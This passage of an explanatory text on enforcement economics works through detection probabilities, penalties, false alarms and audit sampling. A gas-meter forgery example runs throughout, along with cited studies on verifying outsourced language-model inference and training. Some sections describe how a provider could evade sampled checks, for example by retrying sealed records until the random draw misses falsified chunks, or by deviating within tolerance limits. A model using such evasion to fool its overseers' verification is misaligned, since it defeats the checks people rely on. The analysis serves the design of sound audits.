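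The best asset requirement in Shavell's model is always lower than the possible harm. People whose assets fall just short of the harm behave almost as well as people who could pay in full, so admitting them does very little damage, and some of them have good reason to take part. The same trade-off applies to deposits. A supplier could demand a deposit of 40 and check a fifth of readings, or demand 15 and check two-fifths. The larger deposit reduces the number of checks but ties up more of the customers' money, which at 5 per cent interest costs them 2 a year instead of 0.75, and some may not have it. One advantage of a deposit over an asset requirement is that the checker already holds the money, so owners cannot shield it from a court as they can their other assets.

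When attackers differ in wealth, the poorest can determine the checking rate for everyone. If some factories can pay 990 and others only 15, and the supplier cannot tell them apart, it has to check 40 per cent of readings to deter the poorer ones. At that rate, a penalty of 15 also deters a rich factory with the same gain, so raising the penalty would not reduce the number of checks needed. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (1991) reaches a related result for fines in general. The best fine is usually less than the wealth of the richest people and may be less than the wealth of most people.

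Where deposits are impractical, Shavell suggests also holding liable a party that has assets and can control the offender, such as an employer or parent company. Criminal penalties can also deter people who have no money to lose, but prison is expensive. Compulsory insurance suits accidents better than forgeries. Shavell finds that it can weaken the incentive to take care when insurers cannot observe their customers' behavior. An insurer that paid a forger's penalty would remove most of the reason not to forge.

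### Penalties that ignore the size of the forgery

If every offence carries the maximum penalty, an offender has no reason to choose a lesser offence over a greater one. Stigler's example is a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 and so might as well take $5,000. He calls the incentive to choose the lesser offence *marginal deterrence*, and argues that expected penalties should rise with expected gains so that a larger offence brings no additional net gain.

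In the gas meter example, suppose the penalty is a flat 40, the detection probability is 0.2 and the factory forfeits its gain if caught. Its expected payoff from a false reading worth G is then 0.8G − 8. The factory breaks even on a false reading worth 10, expects to make 8 on one worth 20 and expects to make 72 on one worth 100. A penalty of four times the gain would bring the expected payoff to zero at every size.

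A flat penalty of 400 would deter all of these forgeries at the same checking rate, since the factory would only break even on the largest and would expect to lose 72 on the smallest. If nobody forges, it does not matter which forgery they would have preferred. But some attackers will forge anyway, because they are desperate or think that the checker won't catch them. The flat penalty gives them a reason to send the largest forgery they can, because each additional unit of gain is worth 0.8 to them on average, compared with nothing under the graduated penalty.

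Graduating the penalties doesn't necessarily require more checks. If the supplier can collect at most 400 and the largest forgery is worth 100, it needs a detection probability of 0.2 whether or not it graduates the penalties. At that rate, a penalty of 40 is enough for a forgery worth 10. The supplier could also examine large discrepancies more closely. Stigler observes that states pursue people more tenaciously for larger crimes, so both the probability of detection and the punishment tend to rise with the size of the offence.

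The same reasoning applies to forgeries that are equally profitable but not equally easy to find. Raskolnikov argues in *Crime and Punishment in Taxation* that many taxpayers choose the kinds of evasion that are hardest for the government to detect, because the penalties are the same although the chance of detection varies greatly from one item on a tax return to another. If two false entries are each worth 10 and carry a penalty of 40, one with a detection probability of 0.3 has an expected loss of 5 and one with a probability of 0.1 has an expected profit of 5. A single penalty based on the average detection probability would leave the second entry profitable, since it needs a penalty of 90 to break even.

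### Penalties that courts will not impose

Raising F can also lower p. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, considers courts that convict only when they have no reasonable doubt. The probability of conviction then falls as the penalty rises, and imposing the maximum penalty for every offence may encourage crime. Becker had already recognised that judges and juries might refuse to convict if punishments were very high, and noted that English courts seldom carried out the death penalty for less serious crimes even when the law allowed it.

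Suppose the gas supplier detects a quarter of false readings and corrects the bill each time, but needs a court to impose the penalty. If the penalty is 40 and the court imposes it in 90 per cent of detected cases, the factory's expected payoff from faking is 7.5 − 0.25 × 0.9 × 40 = −1.5. If the supplier raises the penalty to 100 and the court imposes it in only 20 per cent of detected cases, the payoff becomes 7.5 − 0.25 × 0.2 × 100 = 2.5, so faking becomes profitable. The higher penalty would deter faking better than the old one only if the court imposed it in more than 36 per cent of detected cases.

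Andreoni concludes that fines should rise with the severity of the offence, which Stigler recommends for a different reason. Better evidence would also help. A failed authentication tag leaves less room for doubt than an odd pattern of gas use, although a court may still want to know who altered the reading. The contract could also make the penalty automatic by allowing the checker to confiscate a deposit. This avoids a jury's reluctance, but the sender can challenge the contract, and the legal limits on penalty clauses that apply to employers may also apply to the checker. It also penalises honest senders whenever the check wrongly flags them.

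In most of the economic literature on enforcement, a higher fine deters more, even where there are good reasons not to set it at the maximum. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2014), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, count Andreoni's argument among the exceptions and add one of their own. In their model, an authority employs an inspector and sees only how many offenders the inspector catches. A low number could mean strict checks and few offenders, or lax checks and many offenders who escape. If both produce the same count, the inspector will choose lax checks because they take less effort. A higher fine leaves fewer people to catch at any given checking rate, so the count may peak at a lower rate. The authority cannot use rewards for catches to push the inspector past that rate, so deterrence can fall. If a supplier pays an outside firm for each forgery it finds, a larger penalty may therefore change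 the firm's checking rate.

### Spending to avoid detection

Attackers can also reduce p themselves. Sanchirico (2006) argues in *Detection Avoidance* that, in practice, offenders' efforts to escape matter as much as the state's efforts to catch them, and criticizes theorists for studying mostly the state's side. Malik (1990) shows in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* that when offenders can spend resources to lower their chance of being caught, the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best.

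With F = 40, a detection probability of 0.25 and a forfeited gain, faking has an expected payoff of 10 − 0.25 × 50 = −2.5. If the factory can halve the probability by spending 3, the payoff becomes

10 − 0.125 × 50 − 3 = 0.75,

and faking pays again. It would pay at any cost of avoidance below 3.75. A checker who measured p against careless forgeries and added a small safety margin could easily miss this.

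A higher penalty still helps in this example, because at just over 46 the factory would lose money on average by faking, even after halving its chance of being caught. More generally, if attackers have a fixed set of ways to avoid detection, raising F lowers the payoff from every forgery that the checker might still catch, so it can't make faking more attractive than honest reporting. But higher penalties lead attackers who forge anyway to spend more on avoidance, which wastes resources and makes them harder to catch. For the factory, halving the detection probability is worth 6.25 when the penalty is 40 and 12.5 when it is 90.

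A higher fine may also lead offenders to forge on a larger scale. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) find that when offenders respond to a higher fine by investing in avoidance, the lower probability of detection can make a more severe offence profitable. If the penalty is flat and the factory forfeits its gain when caught, each additional unit of gain is worth 0.75 to it on average at a detection probability of 0.25, and 0.875 once it has halved that probability. According to Jensen and colleagues, raising the fine uniformly for every offence can backfire, while a schedule that rises more steeply with severity works as intended.

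Another response is to punish avoidance separately. In the example, an additional penalty of just over 6 for tampering with the supplier's checks would deter the factory without raising the penalty for those who did not try to hide a forgery. But *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* points out that the law cannot punish every kind of avoidance. Offenders may avoid creating incriminating evidence or fight their case zealously in court, and deterring some kinds of avoidance does not necessarily reduce avoidance overall. The gas supplier could penalise a factory for a broken meter seal, but would find it much harder to penalise one for keeping no records of its gas use.

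### Lowering the gain

The checker can also reduce the gain from a successful forgery. Stigler mentions that owners of large fortunes protect them by holding non-negotiable assets, which a thief cannot easily sell, and by leaving funds with specialists. A gas supplier could limit how much a single reading can change the bill, for example by comparing it with the readings before and after.

If such a limit reduced G from 10 to 5, the break-even probability with a forfeited gain and a penalty of 40 would fall from 0.2 to about 0.11. If the supplier could collect only 15 of the penalty, the break-even probability would fall from 0.4 to 0.25. The factory that can halve its detection probability for 3 would also lose its reason to forge, because its expected payoff would be 5 − 0.125 × 45 − 3, a loss of about 3.6. Unlike a larger penalty, a smaller gain also deters attackers who have no money,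 and no court has to approve it.

If the gain is a payment from the checker, the checker can delay it until the check is complete, as *OVIG* does, so that a sender caught faking forfeits the gain instead of keeping it. If the checker can collect a penalty of only 15, the delay lowers the break-even probability from 0.67 to 0.4. Honest senders also have to wait for their money, but the checker can limit this burden by delaying payment only for the reports it has selected for checking, since it can catch forgeries only in those.

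## Estimating the detection probability

In the basic model, a single probability, p, covers both detection and punishment. In practice, several things must happen before a forger is punished, and estimating the chance of each is easier than guessing p directly.

### From check to penalty

A forger pays the penalty only if the checker examines the signal, the test exposes the forgery, the checker identifies the forger and someone imposes the penalty. Suppose the gas supplier examines half of all readings and its test exposes 80 per cent of the false ones it examines. The supplier can identify the forger in 70 per cent of those cases, and it penalises 90 per cent of the forgers it identifies. Each figure applies only to the cases that got through the previous step, so the probabilities multiply. The supplier exposes a forgery with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the forger pays the penalty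 with probability 0.40 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.252.

The supplier can correct the bill as soon as the test exposes a false reading, even if it never finds out who was responsible. The forger therefore loses the gain more often than it pays the penalty, and its expected payoff is

(1 − 0.40)G − 0.252F.

With G = 10 and F = 40, the payoff is 6 − 10.08 = −4.08. Using 0.40 for both probabilities would give −10, which overstates the deterrent. If the supplier discovers forgeries too late to recover the money, the payoff is 10 − 10.08 = −0.08, and faking almost breaks even.

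The supplier can use the same figures to work out how many readings to check. When the test exposes a forgery, the factory pays the penalty in 0.7 × 0.9 = 63 per cent of cases, so its expected penalty is 25.2. Using 25.2 as F in the forfeited-gain formula gives a break-even probability of 10/35.2, or about 0.28. The test exposes only 80 per cent of the forgeries it examines, so the supplier must check about 36 per cent of readings to reach that probability. If it checked only 20 per cent, the break-even probability p\* in the basic model, the factory would expect a profit of about 4.4 from each forgery.

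Small errors compound along the chain. If each of the four true figures is 10% lower than the supplier believes (0.45, 0.72, 0.63 and 0.81), the forger loses the gain with probability 0.32 and pays the penalty with probability 0.17. The forger's expected payoff rises from −4.08 to about 0.15, so faking pays.

The supplier knows how many readings it checks, but needs evidence for the other three figures. It can plant false readings to estimate how often the test catches them. Even if the test catches all of 100 planted forgeries, the supplier can be only about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is above 97 per cent, because a test with a 97 per cent rate would catch all 100 about one time in twenty. Planted forgeries also cover only the kinds that the supplier has thought of. Su and colleagues tested their check on outsourced training against five classes of attack and report that none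 succeeded. But they designed it for deviations that visibly change the gradients, which are the numbers that determine how each training step adjusts the model. They do not claim that it catches every deviation.

The supplier can estimate the last two figures from its records of past cases, but those records cover only the forgers it caught. They may have been more careless than those who escaped, especially if some attackers spend money on avoiding detection.

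### Identifying the forger

A failed authentication tag shows that someone altered a reading but not who did it. It may have been the factory, or an outsider who wanted the factory to take the blame. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2018) studies this problem for cyberattacks. In its model, a defender sees an uncertain signal of whether an attack took place and who was behind it, so it can miss an attack, see one where there was none, or blame the wrong party.

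They give real examples of each. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility for more than a year while the operators blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage. In 1998, the US Department of Defense at first attributed a series of intrusions to Iraq, but the intruders were two sixteen-year-olds in San Francisco and an eighteen-year-old Israeli. Their example of a possible false alarm is a worm found on the department's computers in 2008. Most investigators attributed it to a foreign intelligence agency, but it may have arrived by accident.

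The chance of identifying a forger also depends on who else is under suspicion. Suppose two factories send readings over the same data link, and the evidence of a forgery usually fits both. If the supplier always blames the factory that has cheated before, the other can forge without risking a penalty. Baliga and colleagues find that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others attack more often too, because the defender is more likely to blame the aggressive one. An identification rate estimated during a quiet period may therefore be too high once forgeries become common.

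Better evidence can even weaken deterrence if the defender decides case by case whether to retaliate. In one of the paper's examples, a single attacker gains a third as much from an attack as it would lose from retaliation. Three-quarters of attacks produce an ambiguous signal, but so do a quarter of the occasions without an attack. The defender retaliates only if the signal is at least as likely to mean an attack as a false alarm. When each side responds as well as it can to the other, the attacker attacks a quarter of the time. A better detector then gives the defender unmistakable proof of a quarter of attacks. Half of attacks now produce the ambiguous signal, the remaining quarter still go unnoticed, and the attacker attacks a third of the time. This is because the clearest attacks no longer produce the ambiguous signal. If the attack rate stayed the same, more of the ambiguous signals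 would be false alarms, and the defender would stop acting on them.

A defender that can commit to its response in advance avoids this trap. Before the improvement, it retaliated after two-thirds of the ambiguous signals. If it keeps to that rule and always retaliates after unmistakable proof, an attack raises the chance of retaliation by 1/4 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 5/12. This exceeds the attacker's gain of 1/3, so the better detector deters the attack. Baliga and colleagues find that, even without commitment, reducing false alarms never weakens deterrence, and neither does obtaining conclusive proof of who was responsible for attacks that previously went unnoticed.

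### Checking part of a signal

Some signals are so long that a checker can verify only part of each. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, consider a provider that runs a language model for customers and might cut corners. Their software divides the computation into chunks, and the provider seals a record of the values that pass from each chunk to the next. A random draw then selects a few chunks, and the provider must prove mathematically that its record of each one is correct. It must always prove the first and last chunks, which connect the computation to the customer's question and the answer.

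If M items are open to selection, b of them are false and the checker examines s, the chance of finding at least one false item is

p = 1 − C(M − b, s)/C(M, s),

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from M. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no false item. With two false items among 25, the first item drawn is sound with probability 23/25, the next with probability 22/24 and the one after that with probability 21/23. Multiplying these gives 0.77, so a sample of three finds a false item with probability 0.23.

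Lim and Yong tested the formula on GPT-2, a small language model. They falsified one value that two chunks shared and made 2,000 random draws for each sample size.

| Chunks checked, out of 25 | Calculated chance of selecting a false one | Share of draws that selected one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 23% | 24.5% |
| 5 | 36.7% | 38.3% |
| 10 | 65% | 66.1% |

The calculation assumes that the checker never draws the same item twice. If repeats were allowed, ten draws would include a false item only 57 per cent of the time. The formula gives only the chance of selecting a false item, so the checker still has to multiply the result by the chance that its test exposes that item.

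If only one item is false, the formula reduces to s/M, the share of items that the checker examines. In Lim and Yong's largest trial, which used a model with 70 billion parameters, the software divided the computation into 163 chunks. It selected three of the 161 chunks between the first and last, so it would have caught a single false chunk among those 161 with probability 3/161, or about 1.9 per cent. If the provider keeps its gain even when caught, the penalty must exceed 161/3, or about 53.7, times the gain to make faking unprofitable. If the customer audits only one job in ten, the penalty must exceed about 537 times the gain. Forfeiting the gain would reduce each multiple by only one.

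Lim and Yong present these multiples as illustrations and warn against using them to set deposits. The calculation fails if the provider controls the register that identifies the model, can influence the random draw, can ignore deadlines without consequence, or can submit several records for the same job and choose among them. The gain also depends on the attack. Falsifying one value saves little computation and makes two chunks false, while replacing a long stretch of the computation may save much more but makes many chunks false.

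A checker should therefore calculate the penalty separately for each size of forgery. Suppose that the checker samples three chunks out of 161, and that each false chunk saves the provider 1, which it keeps even if caught. With one false chunk, the break-even penalty is about 54. With eight, the detection probability rises to about 14 per cent, but the break-even penalty is slightly higher, at about 56. If all 161 are false, detection is certain and the break-even penalty is 161. The penalty therefore rises as the forgery grows, although it falls as a multiple of the saving.

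The timing of the random draw can matter more than the size of the sample. If the draw depends only on the provider's own record, the provider can keep changing the record until the draw misses the false chunks. On a laptop, each attempt took about an eightieth of a second. Even with ten of 25 chunks checked, a provider would need only about three attempts on average, so the 65 per cent chance of detection in the table would offer almost no protection. The draw must use a random value that the provider cannot predict or influence, and happen after the provider has sealed a single record. Lim and Yong's software can accept such a value, but their cost measurements did not use one.

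Combining jobs in one proof can also make the checking look more secure than it is. Proving twelve requests together took about a sixth of the time that separate proofs would have taken, but all twelve shared one random draw, so the checker does not get twelve independent chances to catch the provider. If each audit made its own random draw and the same chunk were false every time, 37 audits would have a 50 per cent chance of finding it and 160 would have a 95 per cent chance.

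Both authors work for TrueOpen, which funded the work and intends to use the protocol in its network. They declare a commercial interest in the protocol's adoption. They used AI-generated reviews while preparing the paper and acknowledge that these do not replace independent peer review. Anyone can verify the sampling formula, but the claims about cost are based on the company's own tests, most of which were single runs.

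### False alarms

Checks can also go wrong for honest senders. Kaplow and Shavell (1992), in *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability*, examine how errors of this kind affect the best probability and size of penalties in the standard model of law enforcement. In the break-even calculation, a false alarm rate of a costs an honest sender aF on average. Faking breaks even when it has the same expected payoff:

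(1 − p)G − pF = −aF.

Moving aF to the left and the terms in p to the right gives G + aF = p(G + F), and therefore

p\* = (G + aF)/(G + F).

If the attacker keeps the gain when caught, the equation is G − pF = −aF, and the break-even probability is

p\* = a + G/F.

In the running example, a false alarm rate of 0.05 costs an honest factory an average of 2 per reading. This raises the break-even probability from 0.2 to 12/50 = 0.24 if a caught factory forfeits its gain, and from 0.25 to 0.30 if it keeps the gain. The increase is smaller when the gain is forfeited because each extra percentage point of detection probability also makes the factory more likely to lose the gain.

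A sender who risks a penalty even when honest has less to lose by faking. Only the increase in risk deters it, and Baliga and colleagues derive the same rule for their attackers. With a kept gain, the increase is p − a, and the smallest sufficient penalty is G/(p − a). With a forfeited gain, it is

F = G(1 − p)/(p − a).

If p is 0.2 and a is 0.05, the penalty must be 53.3 instead of 40. If p is only 0.06, it must be 940 instead of 157, because faking raises the risk of a penalty by only one percentage point. If p is no higher than a, raising the penalty does not make faking less attractive, because honest senders would be penalized at least as often.

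An honest sender may also lose more than F. In Su and colleagues' scheme, an honest provider loses its fee as well as part of its deposit after a false alarm. In the earlier example, the fee is 100, the deposit is 40 and the shortcut saves 10, so cheating breaks even when it raises the risk of failing the check by 10/140, or about 7.1 percentage points. If honest providers fail 0.5 per cent of the time, the break-even detection probability is about 7.6 per cent.

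### Keeping honest senders

A penalty that deters forgers can also drive honest senders away. If the factory earns only 1 per reading from its gas contract, it won't accept an average loss of 2 from false alarms. The checker must therefore make faking unprofitable while keeping honest participation profitable.

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, show that estimating the detection probability can be impossible. They propose a market in which people with idle graphics processors run AI models for strangers. The market holds each payment for several days, and a worker caught cheating loses all payments still held. An auditor repeats a random share k of the jobs. Let d be the chance that an audit exposes a cheat, and f the chance that an audit wrongly flags an honest job.

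Suppose that a worker completes 2,000 jobs a day and waits seven days for payment. It then has 14,000 payments at risk. Lin and Zhang assume that cheating on one job could gain the worker as much as a whole payment and that an audit exposes 90 per cent of cheats. To deter cheating, the expected loss must be at least one payment:

k × 0.9 × 14,000 ≥ 1,

so the market must audit at least one job in 12,600. They also assume that honest workers will accept losing up to 1 per cent of their income to false flags. If an audit wrongly flags one honest job in a thousand, this requires

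k × 0.001 × 14,000 ≤ 0.01,

so the market can audit at most one job in 1,400. Any rate between these limits works. But if an audit wrongly flags one honest job in a hundred, the market can audit at most one job in 14,000, which is too few to deter cheating. No audit rate then satisfies both conditions.

Holding payments for longer does not help. It increases what a cheat would lose, but it increases an honest worker's loss from a false flag by the same proportion. A workable rate exists only if

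f/d ≤ (share of income honest workers will lose) / (gain from cheating as a share of the payment).

With Lin and Zhang's assumptions, the false-flag rate f can be at most 0.9 per cent. The true limit is slightly lower, because their deterrence condition leaves out the risk that an honest worker would be flagged on the same job. Replacing d with d − f corrects this and lowers the limit to 0.89 per cent. The assumed gain from cheating affects the limit far more. If cheating saves only a tenth of the payment, their condition allows a false-flag rate of 9 per cent. Lin works for a technology company, and an early version of the market is already running, but the result is simple algebra that does not depend on the market's success.

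It does depend on the cheat keeping the gain. In the gas example with a kept gain, the factory breaks even when k(d − f)F = G, and an honest factory loses kfF per reading on average. At break-even, that loss is therefore

fG/(d − f),

whatever the checking rate and the penalty. If the test exposes 80 per cent of forgeries and wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest readings, an honest factory loses 1.43 per reading. If its contract is worth only 1 per reading, the supplier can't both deter forgeries and keep the factory as a customer.

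If a caught factory forfeits its gain from forging, the supplier can keep honest factories by checking more often, because checks then deter forgery even without a penalty. With the same test, checking a quarter of readings requires a penalty of 45.7 and costs an honest factory 1.14 per reading. Checking half requires a penalty of only 17.1 and reduces that cost to 0.86, so the factory stays. Becker's combination of rare checks and large penalties saves money on checking here, but it costs honest factories more. The supplier could also let factories appeal. Lin and Zhang recommend appeals as a way to reduce false flags, provided that guilty factories do not win too often.

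### Stricter tests

Many tests measure how much a signal differs from what the checker expects and flag the signal if the difference exceeds a limit. Honest signals vary too, so a lower limit catches more forgeries but also flags more honest senders.

Suppose the gas supplier compares each reading with a second meter and measures the difference in standard deviations. When the factory reports honestly, the differences follow a bell curve centred on zero. A forgery worth 10 shifts the difference by two standard deviations. The table gives the checking rate at which faking breaks even when F is 40 and the factory keeps the gain, along with the average cost to an honest factory.

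| Limit, in standard deviations | Honest readings flagged | Forgeries flagged | Break-even checking rate | Honest factory's loss per reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 37% | 2.32 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 69.1% | 40% | 1.07 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50.0% | 52% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 15.9% | None | – |

The strictest limit needs the fewest checks but costs honest factories the most. At a limit of three standard deviations, the test misses so many forgeries that a penalty of 40 doesn't deter forgery even if the supplier checks every reading. If honest factories leave when they lose more than 1 per reading, only the limit of two standard deviations works. A supplier that considered only how many forgeries it caught would therefore choose the wrong limit.

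Su and colleagues face this choice because different processors give slightly different results for the same honest training. They measured these differences on ten types of processor and used the largest ones to set a limit. In their main tests, at most 0.433 per cent of honest steps exceeded it. For actual use they tripled the limit, which makes false alarms rarer but lets a cheating provider deviate further without being detected. Even then, a limit set with one dataset wrongly rejected 1.1 per cent of honest intervals from another, while swapping the two datasets produced no false alarms. Keeping fewer records of the training saves storage but may also require a looser limit, because small differences have longer to build up between records.

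Su and colleagues assume a false alarm rate of 0.5 per cent for a whole training job in their payoff calculation. This may be too low, because they measured errors on single steps and intervals, and a job fails if any interval in the sample fails. The sampling formula also applies to honest jobs. If five of 1,000 honest intervals would fail the test and the checker examines 100, it has a 41 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting the job. The false alarm rate for a whole job can therefore be much higher than the rate for a single interval, and it rises as the checker examines more intervals.

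A better forgery makes every limit less effective. If a forgery with the same gain shifted the meter difference by only one standard deviation, the limit of two standard deviations would expose 16 per cent of forgeries instead of half. Deterring faking would then require a penalty of at least 73, even if every reading were checked, and the cost of false alarms to an honest factory would rise from 0.48 to 1.67 per reading. If the forgery produced the same differences as honest readings, the test would flag both equally often, and no penalty based on it could deter faking.

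Clausen (2011), in *Moral Hazard with Counterfeit Signals*, proves a similar result for contracts. An employer wants to reward effort but sees only signals that the worker may have replaced with fakes. The employer can't tell for certain whether a signal is fake but knows how often real and fake signals take each form. As real and fake signals become more alike, the cost of motivating effort while deterring fakes never falls, and it becomes infinite when they are identical. In Clausen's best contract, the employer pays less for signals that are more typical of fakes, and the worker earns no more for at least one kind of suspicious good news than for no news.

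Clausen applies this to websites that earn money from clicks on advertisements and can generate false clicks themselves. Google discards suspicious clicks and excludes sites that produce too many, which broadly fits the model. But in the model, the employer knows what fakes look like, and critics doubted that Google did. In 2007, Google claimed that undetected click fraud made up less than 0.02 per cent of all clicks, and a technology news site disputed the figure the next day.

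## More than one forgery: several signals, several attempts and repeated reporting

The factory could alter several gas readings before the supplier catches one. If each forgery has a 0.2 probability of being detected, ten forgeries all escape only 11 per cent of the time, but the possible gain grows with each forgery. The break-even probability for a single forgery therefore protects the checker against several only if the consequences of detection grow too.

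### The message-authentication game

In the game that Laszka and colleagues analyse, a receiver sorts messages into classes by the loss, L, that a forged message could cause. For each class, it chooses a probability, p, of verifying a message, and it decides on each message independently. If T messages of a class arrive, the receiver verifies pT of them on average, and the total over all classes cannot exceed its computing budget, B. If some messages take longer to verify than others, T can instead stand for the computing time needed to verify the whole class.

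The attacker knows these probabilities and chooses how many messages of each class to forge. If every forgery escapes detection, the attacker gains the sum of the losses. If the receiver detects even one, the attacker gains nothing and incurs a single penalty, F. The attacker cannot send a flood of messages, because the unusual traffic would be noticeable. The game leaves out replay attacks, in which someone resends an old, genuine message with its valid tag.

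The attacker does best by forging nothing if and only if the receiver verifies every class with probability at least L/(L+F). The calculation for a single forgery proves the "only if" half, because if the probability for some class is lower, forging one message of that class has a positive expected payoff.

For the other half, suppose that the attacker plans forgeries worth X in total and that all of them escape with probability q. The expected payoff is

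qX − (1 − q)F = q(X + F) − F.

Adding one more forgery, worth L and checked with probability p, changes this to

q(1 − p)(X + L + F) − F.

The addition raises the payoff only if (1 − p)(X + L + F) is greater than X + F, which means

p < L/(L + F + X).

For the first forgery, X is zero and the limit is L/(L+F). For every later one, X is positive, so the limit is lower. If the receiver verifies each class with probability at least L/(L+F), adding a forgery never raises the attacker's payoff above zero, which is the payoff from forging nothing. This holds for any mixture of classes, and Laszka and colleagues reach the same result by induction on the number of classes.

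Each new forgery puts the gains from earlier ones at risk, which acts as an extra penalty of X. Sending several forgeries therefore doesn't raise the threshold. The first forgery is the most tempting, so an attacker who wouldn't send it wouldn't send a series of them either.

In one of their examples, F is 3 and there are two classes, with losses of 1 and 3. The thresholds are 1/4 = 0.25 and 3/6 = 0.5. If 100 messages of each class arrive, the receiver can deter the attacker with 25 checks on the first class and 50 on the second, or 75 in total. A single rate for all messages would have to be 0.5, the threshold for the more dangerous class, which would take 100 checks.

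The 75 checks per batch are an average, because the receiver decides on each message separately. Roughly one batch in fifty would need more than 88 checks, and a device with no spare capacity would have to skip or delay some checks. Making exactly 75 checks per batch would avoid this, but it would make the last checks easier to predict.

Laszka and colleagues also ran the scheme on a small microcontroller. The average processing time per message rose linearly with the checking rate, and generating the random numbers added negligible time. In a later version, Laszka, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos added a second scheme that saves computation for the sender as well as the receiver.

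### Below the threshold

If the checks do not deter an attacker, they may forge more than once. The table uses the more dangerous class, with L = 3 and F = 3.

| Forgeries | Chance that all escape at p = 0.2 | Expected payoff at p = 0.2 | Expected payoff at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 64% | 2.76 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 51% | 3.14 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 41% | 3.14 | −2.06 |
| 5 | 33% | 2.90 | −2.44 |

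At a checking rate of 0.2, three forgeries and four are equally good for the attacker, and a fifth would risk too much. The condition for adding a forgery gives the number directly. With n − 1 forgeries already planned, X is (n − 1)L, so the nth pays only if p is below L/(nL + F), or

n < 1/p − F/L.

Here the limit is 5 − 1 = 4, where the attacker breaks even on the addition. The limit is the same whether the attacker decides on all the forgeries at the start or sends them one at a time, as long as a later detection would still cancel the earlier gains. The chance of having escaped so far, q, does not appear in the condition.

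The calculation for a single forgery can therefore understate the attacker's profit. In the gas meter example, with G = 10, F = 40 and a detection probability of 0.1, one forgery has an expected payoff of 5. The limit is 10 − 4 = 6 forgeries, and six have an expected payoff of about 13. At a detection probability of 0.19, just under the threshold, the factory would forge only once and expect a payoff of 0.5.

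All of this depends on one detection cancelling every gain. Suppose instead that the gas supplier corrects only the false readings it catches, and fines the factory 40 once per billing period however many it finds. At a detection probability of 0.2, a single forgery still breaks even. Two have an expected payoff of 16 − 0.36 × 40 = 1.6, and ten have an expected payoff of 80 − 0.89 × 40, or about 44. The gains add up while the fine stays the same, so the detection probability at which a single forgery breaks even is too low to deter several.

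The supplier has two ways to restore it. It can fine the factory for each false reading it catches, so that every forgery breaks even separately. Or, once it catches one false reading, it can check all the others from that period and recover the whole gain. The second option puts the supplier in the same position as in the game above, and it requires little extra checking if detections are rare.

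### Dividing a budget that is too small

If the receiver in the example can make only 40 checks for its 200 messages, it cannot deter the attacker. It can still limit the damage, but how much depends heavily on how it divides the checks between the two classes.

If the receiver checked only the dangerous messages, the attacker could forge all 100 of the others without any risk, and the receiver would lose 100. Checking both classes at the same rate is much better, but it leaves the dangerous messages too attractive to forge, because they bring three times the gain for the same risk.

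Laszka and colleagues solve a simplified version of the problem in which the attacker can forge fractions of messages. The best division makes L/ln(1 − p) equal for every class and uses the whole budget. The logarithm appears because the chances of escaping detection multiply, while the gains add. For losses of 1 and 3, the rule means that

1 − p₂ = (1 − p₁)³,

where p₁ and p₂ are the checking rates for the less and more dangerous class. A forgery worth 3 then has the same chance of escaping as three forgeries worth 1, so the attacker has no reason to prefer either class. If the receiver checks 10 per cent of the less dangerous messages, for example, it should check 27.1 per cent of the others.

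The table compares four ways of using 40 checks when the attacker can forge only whole messages. Ties again go in the receiver's favour.

| Division of 40 checks | Checks on messages worth 1 | Checks on messages worth 3 | Attacker's best choice | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the dangerous class | 0 | 40 | Forge all 100 worth 1 | 100 |
| Equal rates | 20 | 20 | Forge three worth 3 | 4.61 |
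| In proportion to the loss | 10 | 30 | Forge six worth 1 | 3.19 |
| Equal ratios | 10.9 | 29.1 | Forge any mixture worth 6 | 3.01 |

The third row is a rule of thumb. At low checking rates, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so making the ratios equal is nearly the same as setting each rate in proportion to the loss. A receiver without a computer would give up very little by using this rule.

The equal-ratio rule does not include the penalty, F, so a receiver can divide its checks sensibly knowing only the relative losses. It needs F to find out whether its budget is enough to deter forgery. For whole messages, the best division depends slightly on F, but Laszka and colleagues find that the rule is a good approximation when the budget is small. The rule is less accurate at larger budgets, but a computer can then find the exact answer easily because the attacker has few sensible options left.

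The receiver should correct the equal-ratio rule by hand so that it never checks a class more often than its threshold, L/(L+F), because checking at that rate already deters the attacker. With 74 checks, one too few to deter forgery in both classes, the rule would check about 52 of the dangerous messages. Only 50 are necessary, so the receiver should use the remaining 24 checks on the other class. The attacker would then forge one message worth 1, and the receiver's expected loss would be 0.76. If the dangerous class were one check short instead, the attacker would forge one message worth 3, and the expected loss would double to 1.53.

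The receiver's loss therefore falls suddenly to zero at the threshold, although the attacker's payoff hardly changes there. With 24 checks on the less dangerous class, forging one message has an expected payoff of only 0.04. A small error in the estimate of F or L could easily put the attacker on the other side of the threshold, so there is good reason to check somewhat more than the minimum if the budget allows.

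More checking can also increase the receiver's expected loss if the receiver checks the wrong messages. Suppose the receiver checks 45 per cent of the dangerous messages and 18 per cent of the others. The attacker's best choice is to forge two of the other messages, worth 1 each, for an expected payoff of 0.36, and the receiver expects to lose 1.34. If the receiver raises the checking rate for the other messages to 20 per cent, the attacker does better by forging one dangerous message worth 3. The attacker's expected payoff falls to 0.30, but the receiver's expected loss rises to 1.65.

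The two figures can move in opposite directions because the receiver does not collect the penalty. The attacker incurs the penalty F more often, but that does not repair the damage. Laszka and colleagues prove that the figures cannot move in opposite directions if the receiver raises all the rates together and keeps them in the equal-ratio pattern.

### Repeated reporting with a shrinking deposit

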